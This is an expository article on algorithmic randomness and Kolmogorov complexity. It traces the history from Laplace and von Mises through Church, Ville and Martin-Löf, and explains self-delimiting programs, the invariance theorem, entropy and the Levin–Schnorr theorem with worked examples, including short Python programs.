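# Algorithmic randomness and Solomonoff's prior: how a sequence with no visible pattern can have a short program

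## Why can probability theory not call one sequence more random than another?

Algorithmic randomness is the mathematical study of what makes a single sequence of symbols, such as one record of coin tosses, random. Its definitions depend on whether a computer program can predict the sequence or print it from a description shorter than the sequence. The field took shape in the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently had the idea of measuring the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. D'Alembert, Condorcet and Laplace had already debated the underlying problem of why an orderly result in a game of chance looks suspicious when it is exactly as likely as a disorderly one, as Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen recount in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*.

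Twenty tosses are enough to set the problem up. Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Each 1 or 0 is a *bit*, and a finite row of bits is a *string*. Here are two strings of twenty bits:

`11111111111111111111`

`10110101110101011110`

The second is the start of a longer string that Downey produced by tossing a real coin for Downey and Hirschfeldt's *Algorithmic Randomness* (2019). A fair coin produces each of the two sequences with probability 2^-20, a little under one in a million. Yet anyone would suspect the coin after seeing the first sequence but not the second. In *Randomness* (2001), Vitányi imagines an adversary who tosses a hundred heads in a row and, when challenged, replies that every string of a hundred tosses is equally likely and one of them had to come up. Probability theory cannot refute him after the event. The only protection was to place a side bet against a hundred heads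 beforehand.

Counting heads identifies only some of the sequences that look suspect. Twenty heads is an extreme count because only one string of twenty bits contains twenty ones, while 77,520 contain thirteen, as Downey's does. But 10101010101010101010 contains ten ones, the most common count, and looks just as suspect. One could add a test for alternation, and then tests for other patterns, but there is no natural stopping point, because every string is the only member of some class, and that class is as small as the class "all heads".

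The first of Laplace's two thoughts about this was that people sort possible outcomes into classes and call the classes with very few members "extraordinary". Among all series of a hundred tosses, the irregular ones vastly outnumber those with an order that is easy to grasp. In *Algorithmic information theory and martingales*, Bienvenu and Shen (2018) report Peter Gács's comment that this argument becomes exact only if one admits just the "simple" classes and defines regularity properly, neither of which Laplace did.

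He also considered causes. If letters on a table spell *Constantinople*, we conclude that somebody arranged them, because that is far more probable than their falling that way by chance. Suppose a gambler believes beforehand that one coin in ten thousand has two heads. Such a coin is certain to give twenty heads, while a fair one does so with probability 2^-20. Twenty heads therefore raise the odds of a trick coin by a factor of 2^20, to about 105 to 1. The same calculation works for the irregular string 10110101110101011110. If the alternative to chance is a machine that always prints that string, seeing it raises the odds of the machine by the same factor. The machine remains improbable only because its prior probability was negligible. The difference between the two strings therefore lies entirely in the prior probabilities of their causes, which the probability calculus takes as given.

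### Random processes and random outcomes

Some of the confusion arises because the word "random" has two uses. Eagle, in *Probability and Randomness*, calls a *process* random if it involves genuine chance, and a *product* random if the series of outcomes is disorderly, however it came about. Neither kind of randomness can be defined in terms of the other, since each can occur without the other. A fair coin that lands heads twenty times is a random process with an orderly product. Eagle also gives a more probable example, in which someone throws two dice repeatedly and writes 1 for a double six and 0 for anything else. Chance governs every throw, but the record is almost all zeros. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness*, the product is random but the process is not. A statistician who picks people whose minute of birth ends in 7 may get a haphazard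 sample of incomes, even though the selection involves no chance.

Standard probability theory, which Kolmogorov axiomatized in 1933, describes processes. The probability 2^-20 is a fact about what to expect from the coin. The axioms don't classify the individual strings the coin might produce, so the theory lacks a concept that would distinguish our two strings, though it makes no error about them.

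Judging randomness by eye is not reliable either. Vitányi compares three 26-bit strings: one that is all zeros, one he got by flipping a quarter, and 01000110110000010100111001. The third looks about as irregular as the coin-flip string, but it is just the list 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on, written without spaces.

### Von Mises' collectives

In 1919 the applied mathematician Richard von Mises tried to build probability theory from the product end. He thought that individual random sequences should be its subject matter, much as lines and planes are the subject matter of geometry, and like lines and planes he took them to be infinite. (From here on a *sequence* is an infinite row of bits.) He called the random ones *collectives* and laid down two conditions:

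1. The share of ones among the first N bits tends to some limit p as N grows.
2. The share of ones tends to the same p in every infinite subsequence that a selection rule picks out.

A selection rule decides whether to include the next bit by looking only at the bits before it. "Include every bit whose place number is prime" and "include every bit that follows a 1" are selection rules, but "include the ones" is not, because it, unlike them, requires seeing the bit first. The sequence 101010… meets the first condition with p = 1/2 but fails the second, because a rule that takes every other bit, starting with the first, selects only ones. Von Mises based the second condition on the experience of casinos. Gamblers had invented many systems for choosing when to bet, all of which had failed in the long run, and he made that failure an axiom. He defined the probability of heads as the limit p,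 so the probability assigned to the process comes from the sequence of outcomes.

Taken literally, the second condition is impossible to satisfy. Suppose a sequence has ones at places 2, 3, 7, 11 and so on. The rule "include places 2, 3, 7, 11…" doesn't depend on the value of the bit being selected, yet it selects only ones. Such a rule exists as an abstract function for every sequence with infinitely many ones, even when no gambler could write it down. Downey and Hirschfeldt call the counterexample unfair to the spirit of the idea, since whoever chose the rule already knew the answer, but a definition still has to exclude such rules.

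Arthur Copeland, Hans Reichenbach and Karl Popper proposed, in effect, to admit only rules that look for a particular pattern in the last few bits. Some predictable sequences pass all of these rules. One is Champernowne's sequence, 011011100101…, which lists the whole numbers in binary one after another (0, 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on). Every block of a given length appears in it with the frequency a fair coin would give, yet anyone can work out the next bit. Every number after zero begins with a 1, so a gambler who bets on 1 at the start of each new number wins every time. Von Mises rejected proposals of this sort because a predictable sequence should not count as random.

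Abraham Wald found a better restriction in 1936. It relies on the *uniform measure*, which extends the fair coin to infinite sequences. The set of all sequences that begin with a given string of n bits has measure 2^-n, so the set of those that begin with 101 has measure one eighth. Any single sequence lies inside such a set for every n, so it has measure zero. This is the infinite version of the puzzle of the twenty tosses. So we can't define a random sequence as one that belongs to no set of measure zero, because every sequence belongs to the set that contains only itself. If a collection of sets is *countable*, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each set has measure zero, then their union also has measure zero.

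Wald showed that collectives exist for any countable collection of selection rules. The quickest proof starts from the fact that the bits a rule selects from fair coin tosses also behave like fair coin tosses. Émile Borel had shown in 1909 that the sequences whose share of ones fails to approach 1/2 have measure zero, so the sequences from which a given rule selects biased bits also have measure zero. Countably many such sets together still have measure zero, so nearly every sequence is a collective for all the rules at once.

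### Programs, machines and Church's definition

The remaining question was which rules the collection should contain. In *On the Concept of a Random Sequence* (1940), the logician Alonzo Church argued that a roulette player gains nothing from a system that exists only as a mathematical function, because the player needs a way to calculate when to bet. Church therefore admitted exactly the rules that a mechanical procedure can carry out. He, Alan Turing and others had just made the notion of a mechanical procedure precise.

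In Turing's version, which is the easiest to picture, a machine has a finite number of parts of finite size and works step by step on a tape, with no limit on time or tape length. A *program* is a finite string that tells a machine what to do. Turing also showed that one machine, called a *universal machine*, can imitate all the others. If it is given a fixed translation program that describes another machine, followed by any program for that machine, it prints what the other machine would have printed. A desktop computer would be universal if its memory never ran out. A sequence is *computable* if some program produces it bit by bit and always finishes each step, and a selection rule is computable if some program always finishes with a yes or a no.

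Some programs never halt. For example, a program that searches the fractions for a number whose square is exactly 2 will run for ever. A little algebra shows this, but Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose a program H could. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input, and does the opposite, running for ever if the program halts and halting if it doesn't. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it ran for ever. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

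Under Church's definition, a sequence is random if it has a limiting frequency and every computable selection rule that picks infinitely many bits selects a subsequence with the same limiting frequency. Each rule has a program, which is a finite string, so there are only countably many rules and Wald's theorem applies. The set of random sequences with limiting frequency 1/2 has measure one.

No program, however, can print any of them. If a program produces a sequence, a gambler can run it one bit ahead and bet only where it gives a 1. Church saw that his existence proof could therefore never yield an example, and he accepted this limitation. Wald had shown how to construct a collective step by step from a list of the rules that must fail on it, but no program can list exactly the computable rules. It would have to weed out the candidates that sometimes never give an output, and the halting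 problem makes this impossible. The construction does work for some narrower classes, such as Church's own example, the primitive recursive rules. These are roughly the rules whose programs fix the length of every loop before the loop begins. A program can list them, so a program can also print a sequence on which all of them fail, even though there are infinitely many.

### Ville's counterexample

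In 1936 the French mathematician Jean Ville announced a fault in all such definitions, and he published the proof in 1939. For any countable collection of selection rules, including Church's, there is a sequence from which every rule selects a subsequence with the correct frequency of 1/2, yet the ones never outnumber the zeros in any initial stretch of the sequence.

Bienvenu and Shen notice that Wald's own construction already yields such a sequence. Suppose the only rule is "include every bit that follows a 1". We go through the places in order, sort them into those the rule includes and those it skips, and fill each group with 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The result begins 010011001100. The proportion of ones among the bits the rule includes tends to one half, and ones never outnumber zeros in the sequence so far, because each group starts with a zero and alternates. With n rules there are 2^n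 groups, one for each combination of rules that might include a place, and the same argument holds. With infinitely many rules, the construction has to change, because each combination might occur only once and the sequence would then be all zeros. Lieb, Osherson and Weinstein, in *Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Jean Ville*, solve this by adding rules slowly, so that there is enough alternation for each rule before the next is added.

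The sequence can be read as a walk that takes one step right for each 1 and one step left for each 0. This walk never goes to the right of its starting point, whereas a walk that follows a fair coin crosses from one side to the other infinitely often, with probability one. The definition therefore admits a sequence from a set of measure zero that no one would accept as the record of a fair coin.

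A gambler could also make money from it. The selection rules miss this because of the kind of game they represent. In Bienvenu and Shen's reconstruction, von Mises' gambler stakes the same sum on every bet, may run up any debt, and wins only if the gains keep pace with the number of bets. Ville proposed a game closer to real gambling. The player starts with a fixed capital, may stake any part of it but cannot borrow, and wins if the capital grows beyond every bound. If m(x) is the capital after the string x, fair odds require

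m(x) = (m(x0) + m(x1)) / 2,

where x0 and x1 are x with one more bit. Ville called such a function a *martingale*.

Against Ville's lopsided sequence, a player can start with one dollar and bet a dollar on 0 every time. The zeros are never behind, so the player's capital never drops below one dollar, and if the zeros' lead tends to infinity, so does the capital. Otherwise, there is some number d that the lead keeps returning to but never falls below after a certain time T. Whenever the lead is d after that time, the next bit must be 0, so the player can bet on it without risk. The player does not know d or T, but can divide the starting dollar among all possible pairs of values, and the share on the right pair grows without bound. Ville proved more generally that for every set of measure zero, some martingale wins against all the sequences in it.

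At a colloquium in Geneva in 1937, Wald defended collectives, protesting that critics who had once attacked the theory for excluding some sequences were now attacking it for not excluding enough. He and von Mises regarded probability as an applied subject, in which any one application needs only finitely many rules. Von Mises accepted Ville's theorem but saw no reason to change the theory. This is a reasonable defence of frequencies as the basis of probability, but it does not help decide which sequences are random, because a definition that counts Ville's sequence as random is wrong.

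Ville suggested adding the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem on how widely the share of heads swings as it settles down, to the definition, but Downey and Hirschfeldt report that a similar counterexample works against the expanded definition too. In 1966, Per Martin-Löf solved this problem by requiring a random sequence to pass all computable tests of a certain general form.

Even a perfect definition of this type would not solve Laplace's problem of the twenty tosses. Any sequence that is random in Church's sense remains so if twenty heads are added to the front, because a finite beginning cannot change a limit. For finite strings, Kolmogorov set aside frequencies and bets and asked how long a program must be to print the string.

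## How does the length of a program measure the pattern in a string?

A pattern in a string lets us describe the string more briefly. For example, "01 repeated a thousand times" is much shorter than the two thousand bits it describes. But ordinary language is too loose to measure this saving. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective* (Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, 2010) shows this with a version of a paradox that Bertrand Russell credited to G. G. Berry, an Oxford librarian. Consider the first string, in alphabetical order, that no description of under 1000 bits picks out. The paper's wording of that phrase has 106 characters, or 742 bits at seven bits each, so it picks out a string that no description that short can pick out. We can avoid the paradox by accepting only programs for a fixed machine as descriptions, because whether a program prints a given string is a definite fact.

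Three people arrived at this idea, each for a different purpose. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, wanted to predict how a long sequence of symbols continues. To do this, he needed to give every possible sequence a probability in advance, and he based each one's probability on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print it. He had published an outline in 1960, and Kolmogorov acknowledged his priority on learning of it.

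In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, first published in Russian in 1965, Kolmogorov (1968) wanted to measure the information in a single object. The existing theory of information started from the probabilities of messages. He thought this approach suited a steady flow of congratulatory telegrams, but he asked how it could apply to *War and Peace*, and whether we must imagine a set of "possible novels" and give each a probability.

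The third was Gregory Chaitin, then an undergraduate in New York, who wanted to define a patternless string. In *On the Length of Programs for Computing Finite Binary Sequences* (1966), he imagined a scientist who watches a closed system and writes down a 1 for each second in which it emits a ray of light and a 0 for each second in which it doesn't. Nobody would accept a table of all the observations as a theory. A program much shorter than the record would count as a theory, and the shorter the program, the more pattern the scientist would see in the record. On this view, a string is patternless if it needs about as long a program as any other string of its length. Chaitin (1969) is a paper of the same title on the statistical properties of such strings. In 1966 he measured a program by the number of internal states the machine needed, and he later switched to bits.

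### The definition

Fix a universal machine U, and write U(p) = x if U prints the string x and halts when it runs the program p. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of x is

K(x) = the smallest |p| such that U(p) = x,

where |p| is the number of bits in p. The program may run for any length of time, which Kolmogorov listed as the one important disadvantage of his approach.

The programs in this definition are *self-delimiting*, which means that the machine can detect where a program ends from the program's bits alone. Chaitin's *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* (1975) describes a machine that reads its program from left to right, one bit at a time, and has to halt on exactly the last bit, with no blank space after it to mark the end. So no program can be the beginning of another, since the machine would halt at the end of the shorter one and never read the rest.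 Similarly, a telephone exchange connects a call after the last digit, without waiting for the caller to signal that the number is complete.

The definitions of the 1960s used *plain* programs, whose end the machine can detect. This gives the machine information that the program's bits don't contain, because a plain program of n bits supplies both those bits and the number n. That extra information is lost when two programs are joined. Suppose p prints x and q prints y. If the machine receives the plain programs joined as pq, it can't determine where p stops, so to print both strings one has to add the length of p. The bits of a self-delimiting program determine where it ends, so the machine can run p and then q. The complexity of the pair is therefore at most K(x) + K(y) plus a fixed number of bits for the instruction to run two programs in a row.

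Self-delimiting programs also have lengths that behave like probabilities. If coin flips supply the bits on the program tape, the flips begin with the program p with probability 2^-|p|. Two different programs cannot both be the beginning of the same row of flips, so these probabilities belong to events that exclude each other, and

the sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p is at most 1.

This is *Kraft's inequality*. It fails for plain programs, because all 2^n strings of length n might be programs, and each length would then contribute 1 to the sum.

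Making a program self-delimiting adds few bits. Suppose a machine simply copies the string it is given, and we want to write a self-delimiting program for a string of a million bits. We put the string's length in front, which takes 20 bits in binary, and before that twenty 1s and a 0, to mark how many bits the length takes up. This adds 41 bits to the million. Chaitin proved that the highest complexity of any n-bit string is n + K(n), give or take a constant. The most complex strings need a program that contains all their bits and a shortest description of their length.

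Researchers use two sets of letters for these measures. Chaitin and many others write H for the self-delimiting measure and K for the plain one. A textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi made K the usual letter for the self-delimiting measure and C for the plain one.

### Complexity given something else

The *conditional complexity* K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given the string y. K(x|x) is a small constant, since the program only has to copy its input. K(x|y) exceeds K(x) by at most a constant, since a program does not have to use y. The difference K(x) − K(x|y) is the number of bits that y saves in describing x, and Kolmogorov defined it (for plain programs) as the information that y conveys about x.

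He gave an example with a table of n random decimal digits and a second table that replaces each digit with the last digit of its square, so that 7 becomes 9 because 7 × 7 = 49. The second table has almost no complexity given the first. The first is still partly uncertain given the second, because a 9 may come from a 3 or a 7. The digits 1, 4 and 6 also have two sources each, while 0 and 5 have one. A random digit takes log2 10 bits to specify, or about 3.32. Someone who has the second table still needs one more bit in eight cases out of ten to recover the original digit, which averages 0.8 bits per digit. The second table therefore conveys about 2.52n bits about the first.

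Chaitin's 1975 version of conditional complexity gives the machine a shortest program for y instead of y itself. Then the complexity of a pair equals the complexity of y plus the conditional complexity of x, up to a constant. If the machine has only y, the error in this equation can grow roughly as the logarithm of the length of the strings. The shortest program is more useful than y because its length also gives the complexity of y, which is hard to work out from y itself.

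### The invariance theorem

All these quantities depend on the machine U. A string might have a short program on one machine and only long ones on another. The *invariance theorem*, which has a short proof, limits how much the choice of machine matters.

Let V be any other machine that runs self-delimiting programs. Because U is universal, there is a translation program t such that

U(tp) = V(p) for every program p,

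where tp is t followed by p. Take the shortest program p for x on V. Then tp is a program for x on U, and the shortest program for x on U cannot be longer than tp. Hence

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |t|.

The length of t depends on the two machines but not on x, so the same constant works for every string. If V is also universal, the same argument works with the machines exchanged, so the two complexities of a string differ by at most a constant c, however long the string is.

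The translation program can be very simple. Chaitin's universal machine U uses a list of all the machines, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. U counts the zeros before the first 1 on its tape and, if there are i of them, imitates machine number i on the remaining bits. The translation program is therefore i zeros followed by a 1, which is i + 1 bits. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff instead name the machine by a string e, which takes 2|e| + 1 bits. Imitating machine number 1,000,000 takes 1,000,001 bits by the first method and 41 by the second. The theorem holds for both, because it requires only that the constant be the same for all strings, however large it is.

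### What the constant hides

Suppose someone wants *War and Peace* to be a very simple string. They can design a machine V that prints the novel and halts if the first bit of its program is 0, and runs U on the remaining bits if the first bit is 1. V is universal, because putting a 1 in front of any translation program for U makes a translation program for V. Every string's complexity is at most one bit higher on V than on U, and the novel's complexity on V is one bit.

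A different design makes the novel as complex as we like. If the first bit is 1, the machine again runs U on the rest, but it loops forever if the result would be *War and Peace*. The only other programs it accepts begin with a billion zeros, and it runs U on whatever follows them without restriction. This machine is also universal and treats nearly every string as U does, but it has no program for the novel shorter than a billion bits. The invariance theorem still holds because the constant c between these two machines is about a billion. For any two universal machines, there is a limit to how much they can disagree about any string, but for any given string, we can find two universal machines that disagree about it by as much as we like.

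Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff accept that such machines exist, but reply that a mathematical model seldom excludes every pathological case and that the intended machines are reasonable ones. Kolmogorov took the same position in 1965. He doubted that anyone could choose one machine without being arbitrary, but supposed that the complexities given by reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. His department at Moscow State University had people guess the next letter in literary texts, and estimated from their success that a reader who knows the language and the style needs between 0.9 and 1.4 bits per character. At that rate, the roughly three million characters of *War and Peace* would take millions of bits, so a difference of a few hundred would hardly matter. Still, Kolmogorov did not define "reasonable" or prove his estimate, and the theorem provides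 neither the definition nor the proof.

For short strings, the constant can outweigh any saving from a pattern. Kolmogorov thought it meaningless to ask how much information 0110 conveys about 1100. For the same reason, program length cannot settle the case of the twenty tosses. A pattern in a twenty-bit string can save at most about twenty bits, and the choice of machine can easily make a larger difference. One universal machine has a one-bit program for twenty heads, and another has one for 10110101110101011110. With a constant in the hundreds of bits, the comparison becomes reliable only for records of thousands of tosses. The choice of machine also causes problems when program lengths are used to set prior probabilities.

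### Why few strings have short programs

A designer can give a short program to any string, but no design can give short programs to many strings. There are 2^n strings of n bits. The number of programs shorter than n − c bits is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1,

and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than 2^(n−c) of the 2^n strings have such a program, which is fewer than 1 in 2^c. With c = 10, this is fewer than 1 in 1,024. With c = 20, it is fewer than 1 in 1,048,576, so a saving of more than 20 bits is rarer than one in a million, whatever the length of the string.

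With c = 0, the formula shows that there are fewer programs shorter than n bits than strings of n bits. So for every length, at least one string has no program shorter than itself. A string is *incompressible* if its shortest program is about as long as the string, and nearly all strings are incompressible.

Unlike the invariance theorem, the counting argument has no unknown constant, so it holds exactly on every machine, including the ones built around *War and Peace*. On the first of those machines, the one-bit program 0 uses up half of the total of 1 that Kraft's inequality allows. All the other programs had to fit in the remaining half, so the designer made each of them one bit longer.

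As Vitányi points out, this gives a precise form to Laplace's idea that regular outcomes surprise us because there are so few of them. We can call a record of a hundred tosses regular if it has a program shorter than 80 bits. A fair coin produces such a record with a probability of less than one in a million. This one criterion replaces separate tests for long runs, alternation, lists of the whole numbers and every other pattern that a program can exploit. The bettor must name the machine before the coin is tossed, just as Vitányi's sceptic would have had to place the side bet beforehand. Otherwise somebody could design a machine with a short program for whatever came up.

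### Three strings of a million bits

To get actual numbers, suppose the machine runs Python programs written at eight bits per character. One reserved character marks the end of the program text, which makes the text self-delimiting. Suppose a program can also read more bits from the tape after its own text.

The first string consists of a million zeros. The program

`print("0"*10**6)`

has 16 characters, or 17 with the end marker, so the complexity of the string on this machine is at most 136 bits. A longer row of zeros needs hardly any more. The program only has to state the number of zeros, which takes about log2 n bits for a row of length n, and less if n is a round number. Vitányi calculates that about 55 bits are enough to encode a row of 9,999,999,999,999,999 ones, leaving aside the program that expands them.

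For the second string, take the first million bits of π in binary, which begin 11001001000011111101. A formula that John Machin found in 1706 gives π as 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239), and arctan(1/k) is the sum of the series 1/k − 1/(3k³) + 1/(5k⁵) − … This program adds up the two series in whole-number arithmetic, with 66 spare bits to absorb the rounding errors:

```
b=1<<10**6+64
def f(k):
 s=t=b//k;i=1
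 while t:t//=-k*k;i+=2;s+=t//i
 return s
print(bin(16*f(5)-4*f(239)>>66)[2:])
```

The program has 116 characters, including the line breaks and the end marker, so the complexity of the string is at most 928 bits. To most people, these bits would look no more orderly than coin flips. Changing the 6 in the first line to a 7 gives a program of the same length for the first ten million bits.

The third string is the record of a million flips of a fair coin. The obvious program for it is an instruction to copy the next million bits from the tape, followed by the record itself. The instruction takes under 200 bits, so the complexity is at most about 1,000,200 bits. The same instruction works for every string of this length, so none of them has a complexity above that bound. The counting argument shows that fewer than one record in a million has a program shorter than 999,980 bits. The complexities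 of almost all records therefore lie within about 220 bits of each other.

But this is true only of almost all records. The bits of π are an exception, though someone who had never heard of π might easily take them for a record of coin flips. All three figures are upper bounds, which one proves by writing a program that works. There is no comparable way to show that a shorter program doesn't exist, because K is not computable.

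### The difference from Shannon's entropy

The theory of information that Kolmogorov found unsuitable for *War and Peace* was the one that Claude Shannon published in 1948. It begins with a *source*, which is a set of possible messages and a probability P(x) for each message x. The *entropy* of the source is

H(P) = −(the sum of P(x) log2 P(x) over all messages x),

and no self-delimiting code for the messages can have a shorter average length. The best code comes within one bit of it. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per toss, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits per toss.

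*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) explains that entropy is a property of a source, whereas complexity is a property of a single string and requires no source. Vitányi illustrates the difference with two people who agree that they will only ever send each other one of two messages, the *Odyssey* or "let's go drink a beer". A single bit is then enough to transmit the *Odyssey*, but it doesn't measure how much information the poem contains, because the receiver must already have a copy. Similarly, if a fair coin produces a million zeros, the entropy of the million tosses is still a million bits, because entropy is an average over all possible outcomes, but the complexity of that string of zeros is at most 136 bits.

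The two quantities nevertheless agree on average. Suppose that exactly 100,000 of a million tosses of the biased coin land tails. A program can print the record by listing all the strings with that many tails in alphabetical order and stopping at the right one. The program needs to contain only the number of tails and the record's place in the list. The list has about 2^469,000 strings, so the place takes about 469,000 bits to write, which matches the entropy of a million tosses.

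The general result covers every source whose probabilities a program can compute. Shannon's method gives each message x a self-delimiting code word of fewer than −log2 P(x) + 1 bits. We can turn the code word into a program for x by putting a description of the source in front of it. Writing K(P) for the length of the shortest such description, we get

K(x) ≤ −log2 P(x) + K(P) + c.

The average of −log2 P(x) over the source is the entropy H(P), so the average complexity of a message is at most H(P) + K(P) + c. It is also at least H(P), because the shortest programs for the messages form a self-delimiting code, and no such code can have an average length below the entropy. For a source with a short description, such as a fair coin, the average complexity is therefore very close to the entropy.

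The entropy estimated for a single string depends heavily on what source one assumes produced it. Vitányi reports that statistical surveys of the decimal digits of π have found no significant departure from randomness. If the same is true of its binary digits, someone who treated the million bits of π as the output of an unknown source, and estimated the entropy by counting how often each short block occurs, would get about a million bits, even though the Python program that prints them is only 928 bits long.

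## In what sense is an incompressible sequence random, and where has probability gone?

The Python program for the first million bits of π is 999,072 bits shorter than the string it prints. The number of bits by which a string's shortest program falls short of the string's length is its *randomness deficiency*:

d(x) = |x| − K(x).

The million bits of π therefore have a deficiency of at least 999,072. By the counting argument, a record of a million coin tosses has less than a one-in-a-million chance of a deficiency above 20. Most such records have a slightly negative deficiency, because a self-delimiting program must encode the string's length as well as its bits.

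d(x) measures how compressible a string is. It also measures randomness, because a string with a low deficiency must pass statistical tests, including tests nobody has thought of yet.

### Why an incompressible string passes statistical tests

A statistical test rejects a small share of the possible strings, such as those with far too many ones. Suppose that a test T rejects at most one in 2^k of the strings of length n, and that a program can list the rejected strings. The list has at most 2^(n−k) entries, so n − k bits are enough to give the place of any string on it. To print a rejected string x, a program needs only this place and a description of T, n and k. Hence

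K(x) ≤ n − k + K(T, n, k) + c, and so d(x) ≥ k − K(T, n, k) − c.

If x has a deficiency near zero, k can't be much larger than the length of the test's description, so a test with a short description can't reject x at a very demanding level.

The length of a test's description matters as much as the share of strings the test rejects. After seeing a string x, anyone can set up a test that rejects only x, which makes k equal to n. But the description of that test has to contain x, so subtracting its length from k leaves nothing. Counting the description's length gives an exact meaning to the "simple" classes that Laplace's argument needed.

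A string of 1,000 bits, 600 of them ones, can be described by its number of ones and its place in an alphabetical list of all 1,000-bit strings with that many ones. There are about 2^965.7 such strings, so the place takes 966 bits. The number of ones could be anything from 0 to 1,000, so stating it takes another 10 bits. The machine reads this count first and uses it to work out how many bits the place takes up, so the two numbers need no separator. The total is 976 bits, whatever order the ones occur in. The bias alone therefore compresses the string by 24 bits, not counting the instruction for decoding it.

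A fair coin gives exactly 600 ones in 1,000 flips with a probability of about 2^-34, so knowing that a string is in this class saves 34 bits. Naming the class takes 10 bits, which are needed because the class was chosen after seeing the string. With 500 ones, the same method takes 995 + 10 = 1,005 bits, 5 more than the string itself. The method starts to save bits only at a little over 540 ones.

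In most programming languages, the decoding instruction would take far more than 24 bits, so a thousand-bit string is too short to support a conclusion that holds on every reasonable machine. But the saving grows in proportion to the length of the string, while the instruction hardly grows. With the same share of ones, the method saves 283 bits on a string of 10,000 bits and 2,896 bits on a string of 100,000.

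The same reasoning applies to patterns unrelated to the number of ones. Terwijn (2015), in *The Mathematical Foundations of Randomness*, remarks that people are bad at inventing random sequences because after three or four zeros they feel it is time for a one. Suppose someone writes down a thousand bits and never writes the same symbol more than four times in a row. Only about 2^947 strings of that length have this property, so a program can save about 53 bits by giving the string's position in a list of them, even if the string contains exactly 500 ones.

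### Why plain programs fail for infinite sequences

An infinite sequence has no finite length to compare with a program's, so the natural step is to require that the deficiencies of its initial segments x_1…x_n never exceed some constant c. No sequence meets this requirement if complexity means the length of the shortest plain program, as it did in the 1960s. Martin-Löf proved that every sequence has infinitely many initial segments whose plain complexity is at most n − log2 n, as Franklin and Porter (2019) recount in *Key developments in algorithmic randomness*.

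Downey's coin tosses, which begin 10110101110101011110, show how this happens. Putting a 1 in front of the first three bits, 101, gives 1101, which is 13 in binary. The next 13 bits of the record, 1010111010101, can then serve as a plain program for a machine that counts the bits of its program, writes the total in binary, drops the leading 1 to recover 101, and prints 101 followed by the program itself. This 13-bit program prints the first 16 bits of the record.

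The trick works on any sequence. If we start with the first j bits instead of the first three, it saves j bits on a segment whose length is roughly between 2^j and 2^(j+1) bits. Since j can be as large as we like, no constant c limits the saving. The saved bits come from the program's length. A self-delimiting program would have to encode that length itself, and the extra bits would use up the saving.

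### Martin-Löf's tests

Martin-Löf's 1966 definition of randomness uses tests instead of program length. A *Martin-Löf test* is a program that produces a possibly infinite list of strings for each k = 1, 2, 3, .... The set R_k of all sequences that begin with a string on list k must have uniform measure at most 2^-k. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every R_k, and a sequence that fails no such test is *Martin-Löf random*. A random sequence may therefore belong to some of a test's regions, but not to all of them. Franklin and Porter compare R_k to the critical region in ordinary hypothesis testing, which is the set of outcomes that lead a statistician to reject a hypothesis at a given significance level.

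*Algorithmic Randomness* gives the example of a test for sequences with a zero in every other place. In this test, R_k is the set of sequences with zeros in the first k of those places, and its measure is exactly 2^-k.

Ville's lopsided sequence passes all of Church's selection rules but fails another test. List k of this test contains every string of 4^k bits in which no initial segment has more ones than zeros. List 1 contains 6 of the 16 strings of four bits, and list 2 contains 12,870 of the 65,536 strings of sixteen bits. For every k, list k contains less than a fraction 2^-k of the strings of its length. Ville's sequence fails because it begins with a string from every list.

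The program only has to list strings that count against a sequence. It never has to confirm that a sequence is safe, and this removes a difficulty in Church's definition, where no program could list exactly the computable selection rules. We can turn any program into a Martin-Löf test by stopping each of its lists just before the measure would exceed the limit. A single program can therefore run all the tests, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and merge them. It puts list k + 1 of test 1, list k + 2 of test 2 and so on into a new list k. The measure of the new R_k is at most

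2^-(k+1) + 2^-(k+2) + … = 2^-k,

so the result is itself a Martin-Löf test. It is *universal*, since every sequence that fails any test also fails this one. The sequences that fail it have measure zero, so the Martin-Löf random sequences have measure one.

### The Levin–Schnorr theorem

In the early 1970s, Leonid Levin and Claus-Peter Schnorr independently found that self-delimiting programs lead to the same sequences as Martin-Löf's tests. The sequences that pass every test are exactly those for which some constant c satisfies

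K(x_1…x_n) ≥ n − c for all n.

One half of the proof turns compression into a test. We run all programs side by side, and whenever a program prints a string x that is more than k bits longer than the program, we put x on list k. Let R_k be the set of sequences that begin with a string on list k. Each string x on the list adds at most 2^-|x| to the measure of R_k, which is less than 2^-k × 2^-K(x). By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^-K(x) add up to at most 1, so the measure of R_k is below 2^-k. If no constant c satisfies K(x) ≥ |x| - c for every initial segment x of a sequence, the sequence has an initial segment on every list and fails the test.

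The other half shows that a sequence that fails some test can be compressed. For each c, we take list 2c, rearranged so that no string on it is the beginning of another, and reserve a program of |x| − c bits for each string x. If the programs were as long as the strings, their Kraft sum would equal the measure of R_2c, which is at most 2^-2c. Making each program c bits shorter multiplies the sum by 2^c, to at most 2^-c. Over all the lists, the total is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. A converse of Kraft's inequality then guarantees that a machine with programs of these lengths exists. Our universal machine can imitate it by adding a fixed number of bits to each program, so the sequence has initial segments that we can compress by as many bits as we like.

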